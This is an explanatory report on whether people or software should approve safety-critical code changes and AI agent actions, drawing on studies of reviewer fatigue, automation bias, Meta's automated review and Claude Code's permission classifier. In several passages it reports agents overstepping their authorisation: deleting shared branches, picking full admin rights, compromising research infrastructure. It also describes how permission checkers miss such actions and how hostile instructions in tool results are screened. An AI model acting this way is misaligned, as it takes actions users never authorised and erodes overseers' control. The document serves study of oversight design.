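# Human or automated approval of safety-critical software decisions: where to draw the line

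## What automated approval is and why companies are adopting it

Automated approval means that software gives the final go-ahead without a person agreeing to that particular case. In a software company, what needs approval is most often a code change, which is a proposed edit to a program. It can also be a product launch, a request for access to data, or a command that an AI agent (a language model that works through a task by running programs itself) is about to run. Engineers have traditionally read each other's code changes before release. Some large companies, including Meta, now let software approve part of that work and keep human approval for cases they class as high-risk, novel or complex. Whether that division is safe depends on how well people and software each catch harmful cases, and on how the company decides which cases need human approval.

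### One code change, from proposal to release

Suppose a company stores medical records, and an engineer wants to speed up the service that checks who may open a file. The service currently looks up the permission in a database at every request. The engineer's twelve-line edit keeps the answer in memory for ten minutes, but this means a doctor who loses access to a patient's file at noon can keep reading it until 12:10.

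The engineer submits the edit with a description and a plan for testing it. Most developers call this submission a pull request, while Meta calls it a diff. Automated tests then run, and a failure can block the change with no person involved. This edit passes because nobody wrote a test for revoked access. In the usual review procedure, as described by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the engineer or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The engineer revises the edit, and the reviewers accept it, reject it or wait for another round. Automated approval takes over the decision to accept, after which the edit goes into the shared code.

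An accepted change does not reach every user at once. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook's parent company typically releases a change in stages while engineers watch the logs, ready to undo it if something breaks. A monitoring program or a person can halt the release at this point, but neither is likely to in the medical example, because a stale permission causes no crash or error message. The graphs stay flat while the wrong person reads the file. The reviewer's acceptance was therefore the last check with a fair chance of catching the flaw.

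A software decision is safety-critical if a wrong approval can seriously harm people, their data or systems they depend on. The twelve-line edit qualifies, although its author would have described it as a speed improvement. So does launching a feature that lets strangers message children, or giving a contractor the password to a live database. The actions of AI agents also count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training models, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

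This definition depends on how bad the outcome could be, but the scores that companies use to sort cases often measure how likely a bad outcome is. A sorting rule based only on likelihood will send a change to automated approval if it is very unlikely to fail, even if a failure would be ruinous.

### Where the person stands

Engineers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who monitors decisions as they take effect automatically and can intervene. Automated approval means that no human is in the loop for the decisions it covers. A human may still be on the loop, or nobody may be monitoring the decisions at all.

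The difference matters most where harm is hard to undo. An engineer on the loop who notices the permissions flaw an hour after release can restore the old code in minutes, but cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record. Noticing the flaw is itself difficult. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They also separate real-time oversight, where someone can stop or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone studies results in bulk and adjusts the system. A manager who reads a monthly table of reversed changes is exercising systemic oversight,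 which may improve next month's approvals but would have done nothing about the twelve lines.

Some developers expect the on-the-loop arrangement to become normal. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has published a ladder of AI adoption. On its fourth step, hundreds to thousands of agents run while a person monitors "by exception". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Cherny as placing Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". They object that neither step includes a check that a human understands the output.

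### Advice, approval and approval in advance

Announcements that "AI reviews our code" can describe quite different arrangements, and Meta runs three of them side by side.

The mildest form of automation is advice. A language model reads a change and leaves comments, as a colleague would, but a person still decides whether to approve the change. The comments may sway that person, who is free to ignore them.

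The same model at Meta can also accept or reject certain changes itself. When it accepts a change that has passed the other automatic checks, that change can enter the shared code without a human reading it. This is approval by a model, and the quality of its judgment directly affects what gets released.

Meta's third arrangement approves individual changes without a model judging them. Engineers sometimes write a small program, called a codemod, that makes the same mechanical edit in thousands of places, such as renaming a function. People review the codemod once, and every edit it produces is then approved under a policy that Meta calls Blanket AutoAccept. The human decision covers the whole class of edits before any of them exist. This reasoning holds only if the edits are alike, so Meta restricts the policy to codemods that fully specify the edit. When a language model generates the edits,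 they may differ from one another, and Adams and colleagues report that each must pass its own risk scoring and AI review.

Automated approval includes both approval by a model and a person's advance approval of a class of edits, since in neither does a person agree to the particular case. A model can misjudge one edit and get the next one right, but a person who approves too broad a class has approved every bad case in it and won't learn of any of them until something breaks.

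### Two ways to be wrong

Any approver, human or automated, can make two kinds of mistake. A wrong approval lets a harmful case through, and a wrong hold stops a harmless case or sends it for needless review. An approver's catch rate is the share of harmful cases it stops.

An approver could catch every harmful change by refusing all changes, but it would also block every harmless one. Meta's risk score shows how this tradeoff can look in practice. The score is a statistical estimate of how likely a change is to cause trouble such as an outage, and it can be set to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that go on to cause incidents. If 20 of 10,000 changes were harmful (an assumed number, for illustration), the score would flag 1,000 changes, of which 12 would be harmful and 988 harmless. The other 8 harmful changes would be among the 9,000 it lets pass. To catch some of those 8, the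 company would have to flag more changes, and nearly all the additional ones would be harmless.

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other because harmful and harmless cases look alike in the information the approver has. A strict human reviewer faces the same tradeoff, since sending back everything that seems a little unclear catches more flaws but also delays more good work. Only better information reduces both errors at once. In the medical example, a test that revokes a doctor's access and then tries to open the file would have stopped the flawed edit without delaying anything else.

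Both wrong approvals and wrong holds can do harm. If a fix for a security hole waits in a queue for three days, the hole stays open for that time. Human reviewers also pay less attention when most of what reaches them is harmless, an effect known as approval fatigue.

### More code than people can read

Review by colleagues worked tolerably while people also wrote the code, because writing was slow, but AI has upset that balance. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI also report 75% or more. These companies develop AI, and other firms may be well behind them. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code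 or manage those who do, and they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code. That figure is older and uses a looser definition.

At Meta, the amount of code in the average change by a human developer rose by 105.9% over one year, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. If both averages describe the same body of work, each developer now submits about three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

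Data from other companies point the same way. In 2025 the analytics firm Faros AI examined activity records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports the firm's finding that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%, the average pull request was 154% larger, and bug counts were 9% higher. Completed tasks rose by only 21%. The paper explains the gap with the factory-management principle that speeding up one step of a process achieves little if a later step is the bottleneck. Heavy AI users may also have differed from other teams in other ways, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the tools.

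Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code per regular contributor rose by a median of 183%, while human review comments per line fell well below their early 2024 level. Comments are a rough measure of how closely people review code, because a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing. Writing about its own work, Anthropic likewise predicts that if its staff cannot keep pace with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

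People are still involved in the process despite the 75% figures. In October 2026 Google DeepMind stated in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it, and that it saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. At OpenAI, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, yet over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People there still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Steering, however, happens while the work is under way. An engineer who redirects an agent twice in an afternoon has contributed to the change but may never read the finished version. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how closely anyone checks the result,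 and a human may well have approved the remaining 12% at the end.

In the summer of 2026, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational software company. Developers who used AI to help with review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to adopt the tools, which would hide a benefit. A simpler explanation is that a human still has to make the decision after AI gives advice, and that decision is what takes the time. If so, a company that wants shorter queues has a reason to move from AI advice to AI approval. The developers themselves gave their best ratings to other measures: more organisational support and resources for review, and more checking by authors before submission.

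### The two cases

The argument for automated approval is that when people must approve more changes than they can read properly, they end up signing off on some without checking them. A program applies the same criteria however many changes it reviews in a day, it leaves a record, and its makers can measure how many problems it catches in old changes before trusting it with new ones. If it approves the routine changes, reviewers have more time for those that need judgment. Many reviewers have already moved in that direction. Of the developers who answered a question about this from Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. StrongDM, a security software company, goes much further and tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The moderate argument, for automating only routine approvals, depends on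 three claims that evidence could disprove: that automated approvers catch at least as much in the changes they get as real, busy reviewers would, that the company can reliably identify low-risk changes, and that missed mistakes are discovered in time to limit the damage.

The case for human approval is that reviewers can do more than check for known kinds of flaw. They can know what a change is for, ask why anyone wants it, and answer for approving it. An AI approver may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and a mistake in its criteria repeats across every similar case until somebody notices. The security foundation OWASP and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a widely used operating system, both require human review of every change, on grounds of security and human responsibility. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale,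 Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an experiment at Google in which the model worked unattended for 11 hours on a program with nearly 17,000 automated tests. The researchers then reviewed its proposed optimisations, released two and rejected four. The rejected changes would not necessarily all have caused harm, but a company without reviewers would have needed some other way to stop them. The case for human approval also depends on a testable assumption, that the people who approve changes read and understand them. Bodkin and colleagues, who want more human control over AI-written code, call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and their criticism applies equally to a tired engineer who accepts a twelve-line permissions change without understanding it.

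## What human approvers catch and miss

To stop the twelve-line permissions change, a reviewer would need enough time to read it and enough knowledge of the rules on medical records to see why ten minutes of stale access matters. She would also have to keep looking for flaws after dozens of harmless changes, read the last change of the day as closely as the first, and keep doubting the change when the tests and an AI reviewer had found nothing. Failing at any one of these is enough for her to approve a change wrongly. Researchers have measured most of these failures, though more often in people checking letters on a screen, baggage scans and data tables than in people reviewing code.

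### Too little time, too little context

An approval in a project's history does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the change. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss describes a reviewer who opens a 400-line change at half past four, sees that it is holding up a colleague, and clicks approve. The entry looks the same as one made after an hour of careful reading, or one made by a rule that automatically accepts routine updates.

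Comments are a rough way to tell these cases apart. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) covers pull requests from five large projects, 64.7% of which went through review without a comment (LGTM stands for "looks good to me"). When the researchers examined reviews by hand, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among those without comments. Developers also made more late edits after uncommented approvals, which left reviewers listed as approving code they had never seen. Yet reopened issues, a sign that a fix has failed, were not significantly more common after uncommented approvals. Many of these approvals were probably correct, since most changes are harmless regardless of who reads them. However, reopened issues would not reveal a flaw like the stale permission, which users are unlikely to notice.

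More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary information. AI agents ask permission by showing the command they want to run, which may reveal little about its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not show what would happen. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often prompts work.

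Developers describe the same gap. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The participants considered an action's scope, its risk and whether it fitted the task, but much of what agents did behind the scenes was unclear to them. How closely they looked also depended on time pressure and how much they already trusted the agent.

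### Rare targets

Nearly all changes are harmless, and this alone makes people worse at noticing the harmful ones. Psychologists study this with search tasks, such as finding a T among many Ls, and vary how often the T is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more.

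Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings, but it made them demand much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which hints at publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

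Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2–5% of the time, but harmful code changes may be much rarer. In the earlier illustration, they were 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

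It is reasonable for a reviewer to expect that a change should be approved. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 changes in the illustration would be right 99.8% of the time. Approving everything is a bad policy only because the 20 wrong approvals might do more damage than thousands of wrong holds, and reviewers learn little about that difference from their daily work.

Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each did about 1,420 searches, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. If so, the problem is partly one of attention, which a company can influence by how it organises the work.

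None of these experiments used code. A reviewer can reason about an edit, run it or question its author, so the percentages do not apply to code review. But a reviewer who has just read a hundred harmless edits has the same reason to expect the next one to be harmless as the person looking for a T has to expect not to find one.

### Approval fatigue

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for approval fatigue in 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI agents in public projects. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The code changes had not become smaller. Approval of code by human authors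 fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it. Some of the reduced effort may also have been sensible, as reviewers learned which parts an agent usually gets right. Reviewers commented less, but the records don't show that they missed more problems.

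An attacker could also cause approval fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic has tested approval fatigue using commands known to be dangerous. In August 2026, the company changed Claude Code's default from asking users to approve individual actions to auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and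 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
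|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed most of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. This weakens a common argument for keeping a person behind the machine, which is that the two make different mistakes. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people as well. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through.

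Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

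The 13.6% may well understate what engineers would catch at work. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, so part of the classifier's lead may come from refusing more commands of every kind. These limits make the exact gap doubtful, but only a large bias could reverse a result of 800 against 6.

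In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's instructions. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either human approval of each action or automated review by a model.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to a classifier was running commands without any check.

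### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people review plans more carefully.

Neither figure measures the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would reject only 1%, so a low rejection rate proves little by itself. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy design or a misunderstood request, and rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent has not yet carried it out.

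The difference is still informative, because users can compare a plan with what they wanted, while few people can work out in a few seconds what a long command will do to a file system. In the medical example, a plan might have read "keep access decisions in memory for ten minutes". Someone responsible for patient records could object to that sentence without reading the twelve lines of code, which would mean little to them.

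Approving plans leaves a different gap, because an agent can depart from a reasonable plan while carrying it out. At Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. A person would have had no reason to reject the plan, and the classifier detected the mismatch only when it checked the action. This suggests that people should decide the purpose and acceptable risk, while automated checks cover the individual steps. People should still be involved after approving a plan. Earlier Anthropic data cited in the *Singapore Consensus* suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

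### Deference to a machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms found in aviation and monitoring work. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they act on its advice when it is wrong. A code reviewer who sees that a permissions change passed its automated checks may overlook a problem the checks did not flag.

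In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves so that they could control every error. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion wrong, and this small extra task led them to challenge fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false objections, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. People who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate.

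Participants corrected 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors recognisable only by applying the task's rules. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Reviewers can therefore spoil a good answer as well as miss a bad one, a risk that Gaube and colleagues also stress. The stale permission resembles the rule-based errors because every line of the code does what its author intended.

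Even so, these reviewers improved the result. Three of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were correct, so someone who accepted everything would have been right 43% of the time. Participants were right in 66–68% of cases. They also caught far more errors than Anthropic's testers did, but under much easier conditions. Errors were common, the evidence was on the same screen, and participants were asked directly whether the suggestion was correct. The tasks differ too much to show which of these conditions helped most.

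Experience with the work seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Some studies did find bias among experts doing realistic work, but the evidence was much weaker than among paid online participants. This is a good reason not to apply the 13.6% to a senior engineer protecting her own database.

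What an AI reviewer shows alongside its verdict can also change how well people judge that verdict. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) collects several experiments on this. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Chen and colleagues (2023) had better results with examples that people could compare, and the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. With language models, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people became better at separating right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. A person can check an AI reviewer's verdict of "access control unaffected" only if it comes with something to test, such as a link to a test for revoked access. Looking for that test, the reviewer of the medical change would have found that none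 existed.

### Better review as the alternative

Supporters of human approval can accept most of this evidence and still object to the conclusion. If reviewers fail because they are tired, rushed and poorly informed, a company could fix those conditions before handing the decision to software. Some of the possible remedies are better supported by evidence than others.

One way to reduce reliance on wrong AI advice is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. A company that has its code reviewers judge first also loses some of the time AI advice was supposed to save, because they have to read each change unaided.

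Smaller workloads address fatigue directly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful with every request, and finds that sending that person more cases can make the whole system less safe, though it did not study real reviewers. Sorting cases in advance also makes harmful ones more common among those reviewed. In the earlier illustration, if a reviewer saw only the 1,000 changes flagged by Meta's risk score, 1.2% of them would be harmful instead of 0.2%, but the reviewer would never see the other 8 harmful changes. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, so shorter queues would not make a prompt effective if people barely read it to begin with.

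The evidence for protected review time is weaker. In Beck and colleagues' statistical models, people who spent longer on the task caught more errors, although the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. In an earlier experiment, forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the rare-target effect. Time may help reviewers who use it to trace what a change does, but scheduling it does not ensure that they will.

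Planting known errors has firmer support. Airport scanners already project fictitious weapons into bag images to train and monitor staff. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 known targets into 250 ordinary searches and found that people then spotted more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting permission flaws might do little to help a reviewer spot a payment flaw. The study also used a high rate of planted targets, one for every five ordinary searches. A software company would have to make sure that none of its planted flaws reached users.

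Other trials give mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the rare-target effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search strengthened people's bias towards answering "nothing there", probably because the feedback nearly always showed that nothing had been there. Telling code reviewers after each release that all was well might have the same effect.

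The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, found no evidence that changes failed less often in organisations that required approval from an outside board or senior manager. These organisations were also 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. This was a survey, and organisations with fragile software may be the ones that add such approvers, perhaps after a bad release. But an approver further from the code usually has less context and no more time, which could explain the lack of benefit. DORA recommended review by colleagues during development, with automated tests to catch problems early.

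### Shared knowledge and lost skill

Review does more than catch flaws. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied teams at Microsoft, where the main reason people gave for reviewing was to find defects. The reviews were less about defects than expected, and also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and produced better solutions. A reviewer who finds no flaws in the permissions service may still be able to repair it when its author is away. Comparisons of catch rates leave out these benefits. They are a reason for people to read code, but people could do that after an automated approval as well as before it.

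People need to find oversight work bearable to keep doing it well. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to examine made the task more interesting, and sharing cases with each other gave them a sense of community, but they still doubted whether the work mattered.

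Reviewers can also lose the skill that makes their approval useful. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of getting AI support. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. If software approves all the routine changes, human reviewers lose everyday practice and see only the cases that demand the most judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. For a software company, that would mean having people review some routine changes even when a program could approve them faster.

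## How an AI model approves or blocks an agent's actions

An AI agent asked to speed up the permissions service might run dozens of commands before any colleague sees its work. With manual approval, the engineer has to answer a prompt for most of them. In Anthropic's auto mode, fixed rules and a second AI model make those decisions, and the engineer gets a prompt only in unusual cases. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan. One exception is that sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy.

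### Which actions the model checks

Claude Code first checks each action against rules written by the user or the company, which can allow the action, refuse it or require a person's approval. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks, apart from a few protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says project edits are exempt because developers can review them later through version control, which records every change to the code.

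The twelve-line permissions change is an edit of this kind, so no model would check it when the agent wrote it. The classifier checks what the agent later sends to the shared code, but its rules there cover problems such as leaked passwords, and a permission that lasts ten minutes too long breaks none of them. By default, the classifier also stops an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. Auto mode can therefore prevent damage while an agent works, but the company still needs another check on the code.

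Rules that users write for convenience can defeat the purpose of a classifier. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode disables the broadest rules while it is on.

### Two stages, with part of the record removed

The classifier is a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier gets the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower, more expensive reasoning.

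Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It removes the agent's own explanations, because a claim such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier" might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of commands, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

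Some actions are harder to judge because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of its commands. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic kept this design after testing alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the command results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages caused it to block actions the user had clearly requested. Anthropic has since added selected facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether the destination of an upload is public.

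### What counts as permission

Under its instructions, the classifier should treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user might have meant only the copies on one laptop. Auto mode should block that command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The classifier should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not permission to start fixing.

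Users can change what they permit while the agent works. If an engineer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from sending code to the server until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that her reason no longer applies. To approve a blocked action, she must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history it will overwrite. Her approval normally covers one action. For some categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, her approval is not enough, and she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

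### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and must find a safer way to continue. The user can open a list of recent blocks and approve one for a retry. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode back on.

This fallback has a person decide on the disputed actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they were answering routine prompts. Someone who gets a prompt only after three blocks has reason to be suspicious and may read it more carefully.

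When an agent runs overnight, there may be nobody to answer. In the original design, Claude Code shut the agent down in that case. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier fails to return a verdict, so a technical fault can block a safe action but does not let an unchecked one run.

### The March 2026 results

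Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions to measure how often it wrongly blocked an action. It also tested the classifier on two sets of dangerous actions. One set contained 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the company.

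| | Wrong holds (10,000 real actions) | Missed overeager actions (52) | Missed data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release an action but can't block one that the first stage allowed. It cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. A company could use the first stage alone and catch more dangerous actions, but it would then block about one harmless action in twelve.

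The 17% miss rate is based on 9 misses out of 52 overeager actions. If those 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 9% to 30%. But the sample was not random, because Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, which leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In the later study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11%, which is within that range, but the researchers had chosen those commands to be clearly dangerous.

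If each harmless action the classifier checks has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session with 25 of them has nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto, a payroll software company, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier does useful work, but those blocks could all be mistakes.

### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

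In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for the next action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

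Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. They found that it let through most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, but they say this result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

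A later experiment with the same 128 requests helps to explain why. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran them on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three products' checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised ones. The researchers found no significant evidence that any checker could distinguish the two.

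For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, however, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that put the action out of scope. A user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that a colleague's files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could delete, and in which part of the system. On the same recorded actions, misses fell to between 8% and 26%, and wrong holds to 2–3%. Both errors fell because the checkers had better information. When the agents restarted the tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action.

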